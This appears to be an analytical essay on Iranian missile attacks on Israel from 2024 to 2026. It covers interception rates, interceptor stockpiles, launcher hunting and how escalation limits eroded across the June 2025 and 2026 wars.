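The morning after the April 2024 attack, the Israeli military said that the defence had intercepted 99 percent of more than 300 weapons, counting drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles together. AP's *Israel says 99% of drones and missiles launched by Iran were intercepted* also reported that several ballistic missiles had reached Israel and slightly damaged an air base. More than three weapons got through, whereas a 99 percent interception rate would mean that only about three of some 320 did.

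In *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* (2025), Steve Fetter, a professor of public policy at the University of Maryland, and David Wright, a researcher at MIT, collected reports of where the ballistic missiles landed. They found nine or ten impacts: four or five at the Nevatim air base, four at Ramon and one near a radar site in the north. On that count, about 97 percent of Iran's weapons were intercepted or failed in flight. Drones account for much of that percentage, since fighter jets shot down essentially all of them.

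The interception rate is lower for the ballistic missiles alone. American officials thought about half had failed, which leaves 50 to 70 that threatened Israel. If the defence engaged all of those and nine or ten hit, it stopped 80 to 87 percent.

This estimate is sensitive to the failure rate, which comes from unnamed officials, because Israel's interceptors did not have to stop missiles that failed on their own. If only a tenth of about 120 missiles had failed, about 108 would have arrived, and the defence would have stopped about 91 percent of them.

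Fetter and Wright also give reasons other than interception for the light damage. Iran claimed that its main missile was accurate to 50 metres, but analysts who studied the impacts estimated that the figure was closer to one kilometre. The warheads wreck reinforced concrete only within 10 to 20 metres. The targets were far from dense populations, and Israelis had time to take shelter. The cabinet's freedom to wait, which the control reading attributes mostly to interception, therefore also depended on poor Iranian aim and thick walls.

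### October 2024, reconstructed from a video

Neither Israel nor the United States has published a full account of its interceptions in October 2024. The most detailed public reconstruction is by the missile analyst Sam Lair, in Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors*, a post on a specialist blog. It relies on a video by Zaid al-Abbadi, a photographer who filmed the attack from a suburb of Amman, in Jordan. His camera faced west towards Israel. It recorded Israeli interceptors flying out overhead and then, some time later, Iranian missiles coming down. Lair's calculation has five steps:

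1. Launch. American and Iranian officials said that Iran had fired about 200 missiles, while Israel reported about 180. Lair infers that 20 failed before Israeli radars could see them.
2. Interception in space. The video shows 18 Arrow 3 interceptors, which Lair recognised because a second stage ignites after the first burns out. The US Navy said its ships had fired a dozen more, probably too far away for the camera to catch. That makes 30 long-range interceptors.
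3. Survivors. By stacking frames of the video, Lair counted 165 missiles descending towards five areas of Israel. Fifteen of the 180 had therefore disappeared on the way.
4. Impacts. About 45 missiles hit the ground, 32 of them at Nevatim.
5. Rates. Lair divided the impacts in each area by the missiles heading there. The defence stopped about 80 percent around Tel Aviv and 65 percent at Nevatim.

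Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* supports the first step with videos from Iran. Lair and colleagues located footage of 45 or 46 launches and saw four failures, close to the one in ten that the official totals imply. Lair attributes the improvement since April to newer solid-fuel missiles. He also infers that the United States, whose satellites detect launches within seconds, wasn't giving Israel the full count. If so, the two forces were less closely linked than Patel described. But Israeli spokesmen may have preferred to report only what their own radars detected.

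The 30 long-range interceptors removed at most 15 missiles, about 8 percent of those Israel detected. Half the shots could have missed, or crews could have fired two interceptors at each of 15 missiles and destroyed them all. Lair thinks the second explanation is more likely but calls this a guess. The defensive layers inside the atmosphere had to make most of the interceptions, with less time for a second attempt.

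Forty-five impacts from 165 missiles is a leakage rate of 27 percent. The Washington Institute, an American think tank on the Middle East, likewise estimated that around three-quarters were intercepted. These rates rest on assumptions that favour the defence. Lair counted all 15 missing missiles as intercepted, although some may have malfunctioned, and he assumed that none broke up on re-entry. The video shows bright flashes during the descent, which could be warheads heating up or missiles breaking apart.

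Lair based his method on Fetter and Wright's. Their estimate covers only the Tel Aviv area. They counted 45 to 55 missiles descending there in the same video, and added five to ten that interceptors might have destroyed higher up. At least nine or ten hit the ground, so the defence stopped no more than 80 to 86 percent. Lair found one more missile, which had fallen in the sea. His result confirms their arithmetic but is not independent evidence, because he used the same video and took nearly all his impact data from them.

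Both studies also use the number 165, but for different things. Fetter and Wright use it for the missiles that survived launch, out of Israel's total of 181. Lair counts 180 missiles that survived launch, of which 165 remained after the interceptions in space.

*Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel, 2025), JINSA's study of the June 2025 war, cites a much higher count from officials with knowledge of the October attack, who said about 100 missiles had struck Israeli bases. That would mean more than half of the 180 got through. Satellite images and press reports support only about 45 impacts, but they could miss craters in open ground within a base or damage that crews repaired quickly. The figure of 45 is better documented, but is safest treated as a minimum.

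The officials told Cicurel that Israel had evacuated several bases, concentrated Arrow on key sites such as radars and deliberately let some missiles land elsewhere. If so, the 65 percent figure at Nevatim partly reflects Israel's choices about what to defend. The Washington Institute also raised the possibility that Israel had accepted hits on air bases and saved its interceptors for cities.

Lair suggests that saturation may also explain the low interception rate. At a leakage rate of 35 percent, 32 hits imply that about 90 missiles were heading for Nevatim, more than half of all the surviving missiles. That many arriving together may have overloaded the software or emptied the launchers. *Shallow Ramparts*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute study of the June 2025 war, adds that Iran had coordinated its launches so tightly that Israeli crews could not reload. The two explanations are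 compatible, because a commander who expects to run out of ready interceptors has good reason to leave the runways undefended.

The difference hardly mattered to the Israeli cabinet that week, though. The 32 missiles that hit Nevatim damaged no aircraft, even though one directly hit a hardened F-35 shelter, and the base stayed open. Elsewhere, Israelis filed about 2,500 insurance claims worth about $50 million. Fetter and Wright calculate that the Arrow interceptors and the remaining damage together cost at least as much as the property damage would have cost without interceptors. Their calculation excludes loss of life and the political effect of 50 or more warheads landing around Tel Aviv.

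If the defences fired two shots per missile to reach the 80 to 85 percent interception rate that Fetter and Wright estimate for both 2024 attacks, the formula gives each shot only a 55 to 60 percent chance of success. *How Did Israel's Missile Defense Perform in the "12-Day War"?* estimates an 80 to 90 percent chance for each upper-layer interceptor. To hold leakage to 4 percent, a battery needs two interceptors per missile if each has an 80 percent chance, but four if each has a 55 percent chance.

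### June 2025: one war and several success rates

Iran fired 574 ballistic missiles at Israel in the June 2025 war, by JINSA's count. In July, Cicurel (2025) estimated in *Burn Rate* that THAAD and Arrow had downed 201 of them, 57 had hit populated areas and the other 316 had fallen in unpopulated areas. Cicurel calculated the 201 from Israeli claims rather than from a count of interceptions. Israel claimed an 86 percent success rate and 36 hits on populated areas, which implies that it tried to stop about 258 missiles. Cicurel subtracted JINSA's count of 57 hits from that total to get 201.

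In August, *Shielded by Fire* gave new figures from Israeli officials. The officials said that 532 missiles had threatened Israel, and that the defence had engaged 322 and stopped 273. They said 49 had hit, 36 in populated areas and 13 on bases or infrastructure.

| What the rate measures | July estimate | August estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles stopped, out of all fired | 201 of 574 (35%) | 273 of 574 (48%) |
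| Missiles stopped, out of those engaged | 201 of 258 (78%) | 273 of 322 (85%) |
| Missiles that caused no counted hit, out of all fired | 517 of 574 (90%) | 525 of 574 (91%) |

The rates in the top row understate how well the defence performed, because many of the missiles were not worth intercepting. The middle row is the best guide to how well the interceptors worked. Ministers care most about the bottom row, although it also counts Iranian breakdowns and misses as defensive successes. The August figures include a direct number for missiles engaged, but they use Israel's count of 36 hits on populated areas instead of the 57 JINSA had found. With 57, the August rate for engaged missiles would also fall to 78 percent.

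Israel's figure for April 2024 counted drones and missiles together, and by that measure the defences did just as well in June. Iran also launched 1,084 drones in June, of which only two penetrated Israeli territory. With the 49 missiles, that makes 51 hits from about 1,660 weapons, so 97 percent were stopped or failed. That is almost exactly the April figure, yet the June attacks killed at least 31 people and injured more than 3,000. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* makes a similar comparison with the short-range rockets of Hamas and Hezbollah. Israel usually stops about 90 percent of those, only slightly more than the 86 percent in June, but Iranian missiles carry far heavier warheads, so each one that gets through does much more harm.

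The share of missiles that got through also rose during the war. CNN's *US Used About a Quarter of its High-End Missile Interceptors* reports JINSA data in which 8 percent got through in the first week and 16 percent in the second half, including 25 percent on the last day. The last day's figure means little by itself, because Iran was firing few missiles per attack by then and one or two hits could change the rate considerably. The rise from the first week to the second half is better evidence of a trend.

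Iran's salvos were shrinking, so simple saturation cannot explain the rise in leakage. According to Cicurel, Iran turned to heavier and more accurate missiles and aimed more of them at cities, where Israel could not let them land as it had at Nevatim. The smaller attacks also came at all hours and kept the crews and the public under constant strain. Israel may also have been rationing its interceptors and firing fewer at each missile. Under the formula, firing one interceptor instead of two at p = 0.8 would raise leakage from 4 to 20 percent. Nobody has published the records that would show whether crews fired fewer interceptors per missile.

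The June figures were still better than October's. Roughly one missile in eleven hit something that mattered, compared with more than one in five in October. FPRI credits the extra American batteries and the smaller size of the attacks, none of which matched the October salvo. According to Cicurel, Iran had intended to open with 500 to 1,000 missiles, but Israeli strikes on its launchers prevented this.

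### How many interceptors the June war used

Estimates for THAAD, the American system, differ by a factor of four. The lowest, which Lair published on Arms Control Wonk, is based on six of Abbadi's videos. He identified THAAD launches by their short burn time and by tracing their direction back to the battery's known site in central Israel.

| Source | THAAD interceptors | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Control Wonk | at least 39 | Launches visible on film |
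| Cicurel, July | 92 | Filmed launches scaled up to the whole war |
| CNN | more than 100, possibly 150 | Two sources familiar with the operation |
| FPRI; Cicurel, August | more than 150 | Officials quoted in the press |

Lair's figure of 39 THAAD interceptors is a minimum, because Abbadi filmed only some of the attacks. Cicurel noted that the videos covered 225 missiles, about 42 percent of those that neared Israel, and scaled the figure up to 92. That assumes the filmed nights were typical. Only two of about 23 interceptors filmed on the first night were THAADs, but 37 of 56 were on the next three filmed nights. If the shift towards THAAD continued through the unfilmed attacks, 92 is too low. The officials' estimate of about 150 is therefore plausible, though it depends on anonymous sources.

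The Wall Street Journal reported on 20 June that Israel was running low on interceptors, but the Israeli military denied this. The shift towards American interceptors is consistent with the report, though the allies may have planned to share the work this way.

American ships also fired about 80 SM-3s. Cicurel estimates that the United States supplied nearly 70 percent of all the interceptors, which implies a total of about 330, or barely one for each of the 322 missiles engaged. At Al Udeid, American crews used about 30 Patriots on 14 Iranian missiles and stopped 13. Stopping 85 percent of missiles with a single shot at each would be a large improvement on October, so the total probably leaves out many Israeli interceptors. Israel has published no figures, and estimates for Arrow 3 alone run from the 34 seen on film to a highly uncertain 131 in FPRI's study.

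The interceptors cost far more than the missiles they destroyed. Fetter and Wright think Iran can probably build a medium-range missile for less than $1 million, while two Arrows cost $4 to 8 million and two SM-3s $20 to 25 million. FPRI estimates that defending Israel in June cost between $2.7 and $4.7 billion. Cicurel argues that the war cost Iran more relative to GDP per capita, but that is an odd measure because a government pays for missiles out of the whole economy. He also cites the Israeli defence ministry's claim that interceptions prevented $15 billion in damage. Spread over 273 missiles, that is about $55 million each, more than all the insurance claims from October combined. The June missiles did threaten cities and a refinery, but the ministry had a strong incentive to choose a high figure.

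Replacing the interceptors was harder than paying for them, because factories could not build them quickly. According to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, the US military had received 534 THAAD interceptors by 2025, none of them since July 2023. Production had shifted to foreign orders, including one from Saudi Arabia for 360, and the next American delivery was not due until April 2027. Subtracting 150 leaves 384, exactly enough to fill the launchers of all eight American batteries once.

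### Stocks during the 2026 war

The 2026 war therefore began before the United States had replaced the THAADs it fired in June 2025. In May 2026 The Washington Post's *U.S. bears brunt of Israel's missile defense, Pentagon assessments show* reported that the United States had fired more than 200 THAADs, roughly half of its remaining stock, and more than 100 SM-3 and SM-6 naval interceptors in Israel's defence during the new war. Israel had fired fewer than 100 Arrows and about 90 David's Sling interceptors, some of them against weapons from Yemen and Lebanon. Officials said the two countries had agreed in advance that American systems would handle most of the ballistic missiles.

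American forces used many more interceptors to protect their own bases and the Gulf states. Crissy (2026) reports in *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* that Pentagon estimates from April put Patriot use at more than 1,200. In July, Park estimated in a CSIS analysis, *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, that fewer than 1,000 Patriot and about 250 THAAD interceptors remained. A think tank estimated that the Patriot stockpile had fallen by some 65% since the war began, ABC News reported in *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026).

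Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026) relayed a CNN report in August that the war had used up nearly 80 percent of the THAADs but only half of the Patriots. If the United States started the war with about 384 THAADs, that would leave fewer than 80, a third of Park's estimate. The reports may use different starting stocks, but they all describe a serious shortage. An American official called the stocks "extremely low" in ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026), though analysts in the same article thought the United States could still fight a full-scale war.

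The state of Israel's own stock is less clear. The Washington Post's sources said that Israel had preserved its best interceptors by relying on American ones. But in July the Israeli military warned that its stocks were depleted after about 1,000 days of fighting (Azulay, 2026, *IDF warns depleted stockpiles are undermining readiness for next Iran war*). The military had a reason to sound alarmed, because it was then in a budget dispute with the treasury, while American officials irritated by the unequal burden had a reason to describe Israel as well supplied.

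By late summer both governments were trying to speed up production. A Pentagon memo gave arms makers three weeks to present plans for faster output, according to Ynetnews' *Pentagon warns arms makers to accelerate output as U.S. munitions crisis grows* (2026). The chairman of IAI, which makes Arrow, said in September that its production lines were running around the clock and that larger stocks would need more money (Eichner, *'I'll never sleep soundly'*, 2026). Later that month, Watkins still warned of critical shortages unless the Pentagon moved quickly (*Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal*, 2026).

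Iran was running down its stock too. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, estimates that Iran launched 2,200 to 2,400 missiles in its four operations since April 2024. Subtracting about 900 for the first three leaves about 1,300 to 1,500 for the 2026 war, many of them aimed at the Gulf states. Before the ceasefire of 8 April, Iran relied increasingly on drones and saved its remaining missiles. How many it had left is disputed. The Post reported in May that American intelligence thought Iran still had about 70 percent of its pre-war missiles, although President Trump had called the arsenal "mostly decimated".

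### How long the defence can buy time

A successful defence against a single salvo gave the Israeli cabinet days to decide how to respond, as in April 2024. In a longer war, the stock of interceptors limits how long the defence can hold. The United States fired about 150 THAAD interceptors in the twelve days of June 2025, or 12 to 13 a day. At that rate, the 250 that Park counted in July 2026 would last 20 days. In the 2026 war, the United States used just over 200 to defend Israel in about 40 days of fighting before the April ceasefire. At that slower rate, 250 would last about seven weeks. The interceptors available to Israel would run out sooner in both cases, because Washington would not fire its last THAADs for Israel while it also had to protect its own troops and its allies in Asia. Even with a factory capacity of about 100 a year, replacing the 150 fired in June 2025 alone would take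 a year and a half.

The defence would also weaken before the interceptors ran out. Crews who have to save interceptors fire fewer shots at each missile or leave more places undefended, so more missiles get through. Israel would move from the formula's row for two shots per missile towards the row for one. Park expects shortages to force the United States and its partners to take more of these risks.

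This tolerance for leakage depends on the warheads being conventional, because no cabinet could treat a leaky defence as a reason to wait if they were nuclear. Fetter and Wright point out that a defence that stops 85 percent would have an 80 percent chance of letting through at least one of ten nuclear missiles.

Leaders also do not always show restraint when missile defence gives them more time. Cicurel found that high interception rates in June 2025 spared Israel's leaders urgent pressure to end the war, and they used the time to bomb a wider range of targets. By the end, he writes, falling interceptor stocks and continued hits had made Israeli officials keen to stop.

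A shortage of interceptors may also have influenced Washington in July 2026. Crissy cites a New York Times report that Trump put off a major escalation partly because an Iranian response could use up the Patriot interceptors in the region. A ballistic missile had just killed American troops in Jordan. Eran Ortal, a retired Israeli general whom Crissy interviewed, cautioned that nobody could know whether the shortage was the deciding factor.

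A shortage of interceptors can also push a government towards attack. A government that expects to run out has to end the fighting or destroy the enemy's missiles before launch, which works best if it strikes first. Lair thinks Israel learned from the October 2024 salvo that it could not keep absorbing attacks of that size, and that this probably encouraged it to target Iran's launchers and missile bases in June 2025.

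## Did the limits hold? The June 2025 war and the 2026 war

Israel opened the June 2025 war with a surprise attack far larger than anything either side had tried in 2024. Calibrated escalation has to leave the other side room to stop, and a surprise attack meant to kill the enemy's commanders leaves little. Yet the war ended after twelve days, and several decisions during it look like deliberate limits, so the term fits some parts of the war much better than others.

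### Israel's opening attack

The first aircraft struck at about 3 a.m. Israeli time on 13 June. By 6.25 a.m. the air force had reportedly completed five waves, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. In the initial attacks, about 200 fighter jets used more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets. The strikes killed Iran's three most senior officers: Mohammad Bagheri, the chief of the general staff; Hossein Salami, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards; and Gholam-Ali Rashid, who led Iran's wartime headquarters. They also killed General Hajizadeh, the missile commander, and the heads of his missile, drone and air defence commands. Salami and Hajizadeh had said publicly that Iran held back in April 2024.

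Israel's government started the June 2025 war at a time it chose, after months of preparation and without an Iranian attack to trigger it. Israel deliberately spared Iran's political leaders, which probably made the war easier to end because somebody in Tehran still had the authority to accept a ceasefire. Israel also left alone the enrichment plant at Fordow, but only because its heaviest bunker-busting bombs, of about 5,000 pounds, could not reach the plant deep inside a mountain.

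Israel bombed the enrichment complex at Natanz on the first day of the June 2025 war. At Biden's urging, it had left Iran's main nuclear sites out of its October 2024 reply.

Other limits disappeared during the war. On 14 June Israel struck Iranian energy sites for the first time, in retaliation for missile attacks on its territory. It hit two gas refineries in the south, then a fuel depot and an oil refinery near Tehran. It reportedly struck buildings of the foreign and justice ministries on 15 June, and it bombed the state broadcaster on 16 June. On 23 June it attacked the headquarters of the Basij, a militia that suppresses protests, and the entrance of Evin prison, where Iran held dissidents. Israel still did not try to kill Khamenei.

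### Iran's shrinking salvos

Iran's surviving leaders ordered a reply within a day. The first night was the heaviest, and the number of ballistic missiles then fell quickly, as the counts in Cicurel (2025), in *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates*, show:

| Date in June 2025 | Ballistic missiles fired at Israel |
|---|---|
| 13–14, overnight | 200 |
| 14–15 | 105 |
| 16 | 68 |
| 17 | 37 |
| 18 | 31 |
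| 19 | 50 |
| 20 | 26 |
| 21 | 5 |
| 22 | 27 |
| 23 | 9 |
| 24 | 16 |

Long War Journal's *Israel targets Iranian ballistic missile launchers and infrastructure* (2025) gives a lower figure for the first day, "more than 100", but records the same early decline.

Iran might have fired less because it wanted the war to stay small, or because it could no longer fire as much. The Israeli military favoured the second explanation, saying that Iran was struggling to coordinate large attacks and was not saving its missiles, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report June 18 2025 Evening Edition* (2025). Israeli officers had a reason to credit their own pilots, but Iran's choice of weapons supports their explanation.

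As the salvos shrank, Iran made each missile more dangerous. On 19 and 20 June it used cluster warheads, which scatter many small bombs. After the American strikes on 22 June, Iranian state television said that Iran had launched a Khorramshahr-4, whose 1,500-kilogram payload is at least twice that of the missiles Iran had fired before. Ten of the 27 missiles fired that day hit populated areas, Iran's best result of the war. These changes suggest that Iran was not trying to limit the harm.

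Cicurel attributes the smaller attacks mainly to Israel's destruction of launchers and stored missiles. Firing was also risky because each launch showed Israel where the launcher was. Iran began with waves of 20 to 33 missiles, mostly at night. It then spread its attacks over more of the day and often sent one to three missiles ahead of a larger group. This exposed fewer launchers at once and kept Israelis in their shelters for longer.

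Iran did not try to close the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil, and it left the Gulf states alone except for one attack on an American base. It gave up little military advantage by keeping to these limits, and they helped it avoid a wider war that it was in no condition to fight. Iran seems to have limited where it fought while trying to do as much damage to Israel as it could with its remaining launchers.

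### The American strikes and the reply at Al Udeid

President Trump brought the United States into the attack on Iran on 22 June. Between 2.10 and 2.35 a.m. Iranian time, six B-2 stealth bombers dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow, and a seventh dropped two on Natanz. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at the nuclear site near Isfahan. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, this was the first time the 30,000-pound bomb had been used in combat.

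The operation hit three nuclear sites and left Iran's government, oil industry and remaining missile forces alone. The targets were few but important. The United States had opposed an Israeli attack on such sites in October 2024, and now its bombers did the part of the job that Israel could not.

Iran had dismissed the April 2024 strike near Isfahan as the work of infiltrators, but it could not do the same with this attack. Its officials still disagreed in public about the damage. On 26 June the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, conceded that the facilities had been seriously damaged, while Khamenei said in a recorded speech that the strikes "did nothing significant".

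By then Iran had already replied, firing 14 missiles on the evening of 23 June at Al Udeid, the American base in Qatar. The B-2s had dropped 14 bombs, so Iran probably chose the number to show that it was answering in kind and no more. Iran gave advance notice, nobody died, and there were no reported injuries. Qatar said defences had stopped 13 of the missiles, whereas Iran claimed six hits. Trump thanked Iran for the warning and called the attack "a very weak response".

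This decision fits the idea of a calibrated attack better than any other in the war. Iran chose a military target, limited the number of missiles and warned the United States, which publicly recognised the limit. Trump decided against retaliating, as he had after the attack on Al-Asad in January 2020. The warning made Iran's intent easier to judge this time, because the United States did not have to infer it from the damage alone.

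Even so, Iran fired ballistic missiles at a populated area near Qatar's capital, and at least one got through. A stray warhead could have killed Qataris or Americans and made it very hard for Trump to call the response weak. Qatar's government called the violation of its airspace part of a dangerous escalation, although it later helped arrange the ceasefire.

### A ceasefire with several starting times

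Accounts differ on who asked for the ceasefire. Some sources say Tehran asked Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Oman to get Trump to press Israel. Others say Trump asked the emir of Qatar to mediate after the attack on Al Udeid. Trump said Israel and Iran had come to him at almost the same time.

Both sides still had the means to fight. Cicurel cites Israeli estimates that Iran had 1,000 to 1,500 medium-range missiles and about 100 launchers left. He projected that Iranian fire could fall below five missiles a day by the end of June, but that one or two a day would probably still have hit populated areas. Israel controlled the air over much of Iran and could have continued bombing. Both governments had to choose to stop, though falling stocks of launchers and interceptors gave them good reasons to do so.

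Trump announced the ceasefire at 6.02 p.m. in Washington on 23 June, just after 1 a.m. on 24 June in Israel. His terms were confusing. Iran would stop in about six hours and Israel twelve hours after that, but each side was also to remain "peaceful and respectful" while the other observed its ceasefire. Araghchi said Iran had agreed to nothing, although it would stop firing if Israel stopped by 4 a.m. Tehran time (3.30 a.m. in Israel). On one reading of Trump's announcement, Israel could keep bombing until the evening, whereas Iran expected it to stop before dawn.

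Both countries kept firing into the morning. Iran sent three salvos towards the Israeli city of Beersheba, and Israel said Iran had launched the last at 7.06, minutes after the ceasefire was due to begin. At 10.25 Israel reported intercepting two more missiles. Iran first denied launching anything after the ceasefire and later said Israel had continued its strikes until nine.

Trump pressed Netanyahu to call off a large retaliatory attack while Israeli jets were on their way. Israel reduced the operation to a strike on a single radar installation near Tehran, which appears to have been its last air strike of the war. Iran did not respond, and the exchange ended with an Israeli strike on a radar, as it had in April 2024.

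The phone call could work because aircraft can turn round. Tehran is about 1,500 kilometres from Israel, so a fighter needs well over an hour to get there, and its crew can receive new orders on the way. A ballistic missile covers the distance in about 12 minutes, and nobody can recall it. If Israel had retaliated with ballistic missiles, Trump's call would probably have come too late.

This is strong evidence for the control reading, since Trump stopped most of an attack that was already under way. But he could do this partly because Israel depended on American weapons and protection. Two rivals without such a powerful outsider might have gone back to war over five minutes and an unclear deadline.

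The war was much deadlier than the exchanges of 2024. Israel counted 33 deaths, including one off-duty soldier, and more than 3,200 wounded. *Proceedings July 2025* (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, gives a lower figure of 28 deaths from missiles that hit population centres, and reports that the attacks displaced over 13,000 people. Iran's government reported 1,060 dead. HRANA, a human rights organisation, counted 1,190: 436 civilians, 435 military personnel and 319 people it could not identify. By any of these figures, more than 30 people died in Iran for each person who died in Israel.

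"Calibrated escalation" describes the end of the June 2025 war far better than its beginning. Israel's opening attack aimed to disarm Iran, and Iran replied with nearly everything it could safely launch. The clearest efforts to give the other side a way to de-escalate came in the last three days.

### Why hunting launchers rewards the first strike

Israel's campaign against Iran's launchers did much to reduce the salvos. Most of the launchers are trucks that carry a missile, raise it upright and fire it. Iran kept many of them, with their missiles, in tunnels it calls missile cities. The tunnels protected the launchers from bombs, but crews had to drive them outside to fire.

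Israel first had to keep aircraft over Iran, so it destroyed early-warning radars in the opening strikes. Within days, its fighters and armed drones could circle above the launch areas. They bombed tunnel entrances to trap launchers inside, and attacked those outside while they were moving or preparing to fire. The BESA Center calls this "offensive defense". It judges from Israeli videos that most of the launchers hit still carried unfired missiles, but says nobody can tell how many launches Israel prevented.

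By 16 June Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, and two days later it claimed to have destroyed about half of Iran's launchers. Its final count was 250 out of 350. Iran began the war with about seven missiles for each launcher and ended it with 10 to 15, so the shortage of launchers had come to limit its fire more than the supply of missiles did. Atashjameh, writing for the US Marine Corps University, concludes that losing launchers can cripple a missile force as badly as losing missiles.

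The value of destroying launchers depends on the limits of missile defence. The invented defence in the saturation example has 200 interceptors ready, each with an 80 percent chance of stopping a missile. It lets through 140 of 300 missiles fired at once, but only four of 100. Destroying 200 of 300 loaded launchers before they fire therefore removes two-thirds of the missiles but prevents 97 percent of the hits.

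With 600 interceptors ready, the same defence could fire two at each of the 300 missiles and let through only 12. Striking first could then prevent at most 12 hits instead of 136. A government therefore has much more to gain from attacking early if it fears saturation than if it has interceptors to spare.

The side that owns the launchers also has a reason to strike first, because it gets 140 hits if it fires first and only four if it waits until 200 launchers are gone. Each side then has to worry that the other has noticed this too. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, in which one side may strike only because it expects the other to strike out of the same fear.

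Leaders can face pressure to strike first even when no machine decides anything. Officers can work out the advantage of going first during peacetime planning, and ministers can debate it for weeks and still conclude that waiting is too dangerous. Software may help to find the launchers, but the pressure would exist even if people did all the searching.

The pressure to fire first grows where air defences are weak. FPRI thinks North Korea could conclude from Iran's experience that it must move its missiles out of their tunnels early in a crisis and fire first. CSBA's *Nuclear Proliferation in the Middle East*, an older report, warned that sending missile defences to the region during a crisis could create a similar "use-it-or-lose-it" pressure on nuclear-armed states. Conventional missiles are also worth less to a government that expects to lose them or expects the enemy's missile defences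 to improve.

In practice, launcher hunts are less decisive than the arithmetic suggests. Israel took twelve days to destroy 250 launchers, during which Iran fired 574 missiles. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that American launcher hunts in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 had limited results, and that Israel's 2025 campaign was arguably the first to succeed on a large scale. Iran also did not fire first in June 2025 or February 2026, despite the incentive to do so. It was the weaker side, and a surprise attack would have started the war it had most reason to fear.

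Before the 2026 war, Israel nevertheless planned to strike Iran's missile launchers early. In The Algemeiner's *Israel Shores Up Air Defenses, Expected to Hit Iran Launchers Early*, the missile analyst Tal Inbar said that Israel had put more emphasis on early strikes to reduce the number of missiles it would have to intercept. This mattered because the fighting in 2025 had significantly reduced Israeli and American interceptor stocks, according to JINSA's *Israel Facing Prospect of War With a Depleted Missile Defense*.

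The results in 2026 were mixed. Israel said it had destroyed more than 300 launchers, and JINSA's *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out* reported a 90 percent fall in Iranian launches early in the war. But The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in mid-March that the number of surviving launchers had barely changed during a week of intensive bombing. Launches can fall because crews are hiding, and they may later bring their launchers back into use. *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, a newsletter article by the pseudonymous secretaryrofdefenserock, relays a New York Times report that Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

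Hunting launchers and commanders also encourages a government to give up central control. In Hvylya's *Israel claims 300 missile launchers destroyed*, the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann attributes Iran's scattered launches in 2026 to launcher losses and disrupted command. He thinks Iran had to rely on "increasingly small units operating under forward-delegated authority", meaning that junior commanders could fire without asking the capital. Hoffmann inferred this from the pattern of launches rather than from Iranian orders. If he is right, Iran did what Horowitz expects of governments that fear losing their leaders, and delegated the decision to people rather than machines. Such delegation also makes a war harder to stop, because a leader who accepts a ceasefire has to reach every unit that already has permission to fire.

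### The 2026 war

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran together. Trump gave the American order the evening before. One of the first Israeli strikes killed Khamenei and several senior officials at his residential compound, so the two governments had abandoned the limit that had protected Iran's political leaders in June 2025.

Iran fired its first missiles about two and a half hours after the American command announced the attack. In April 2024 it had taken twelve days to reply. Two and a half hours is still far slower than machine speed and leaves time for people to give orders. But the supreme leader was dead and the command was under attack, so Iran had probably prepared those orders in advance.

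Iran's targets had changed as much as its timing. It attacked Israel as well as American bases and other sites in Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Jordan and northern Iraq. Drones and missiles struck residential districts in Dubai. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. In June 2025 it had warned Washington before firing 14 missiles at one base, but now it was trying to make the whole region suffer from the war.

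Pakistan mediated a ceasefire that began on 8 April. Both sides broke it repeatedly, and the United States kept up a naval blockade of Iran. In mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and the lifting of sanctions. They were still exchanging attacks later that month but agreed to stop before meeting again, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*.

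Fighting resumed on 8 July. Dominican Republic Post's *US-Iran war* (2026) reports that after two days of American attacks, an American official still insisted that Washington was committed to negotiations. Low-level fighting continued on and off, and the 17 August deadline for a final agreement passed without one.

In early November, days of talks with Qatari mediators produced altered proposals but no breakthrough. Iranian sources quoted in Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end* (2026) thought a new American attack was more likely than a deal. A week later, Trump called renewed attacks "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026).

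On 5 December Araghchi said in Qatar that Iran would return to talks once it was confident Washington was serious, and that the June memorandum could be a basis for them. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's demands* reports that Iran has set seven demands for resuming talks and reopening the strait, and also wants an interim agreement to end the war in Lebanon. Araghchi said Washington could choose diplomacy or a new war and that Iran was prepared for either.

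The strait was still closed that day, and a commander of the Guards' navy promised to break the American blockade. By his figures, reported in Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), traffic had fallen about 95 percent, from more than 3,600 vessels a month to five or six a day.

### A slow failure or separate choices?

The limits of 2024 did not last. Most of the important ones survived at least one exchange before a government abandoned them.

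| Limit | Last exchange in which it held | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Israel spares Iran's main nuclear sites | October 2024 | 13 June 2025 |
| Israel spares Iran's oil and gas industry | October 2024 | 14 June 2025 |
| The United States defends Israel but does not attack Iran | October 2024 | 22 June 2025 |
| Israel spares Iran's political leaders | June 2025 | 28 February 2026 |
| Iran leaves the Gulf states alone, apart from one forewarned strike | June 2025 | 28 February 2026 |
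| Iran leaves the Strait of Hormuz open | June 2025 | After 28 February 2026 |

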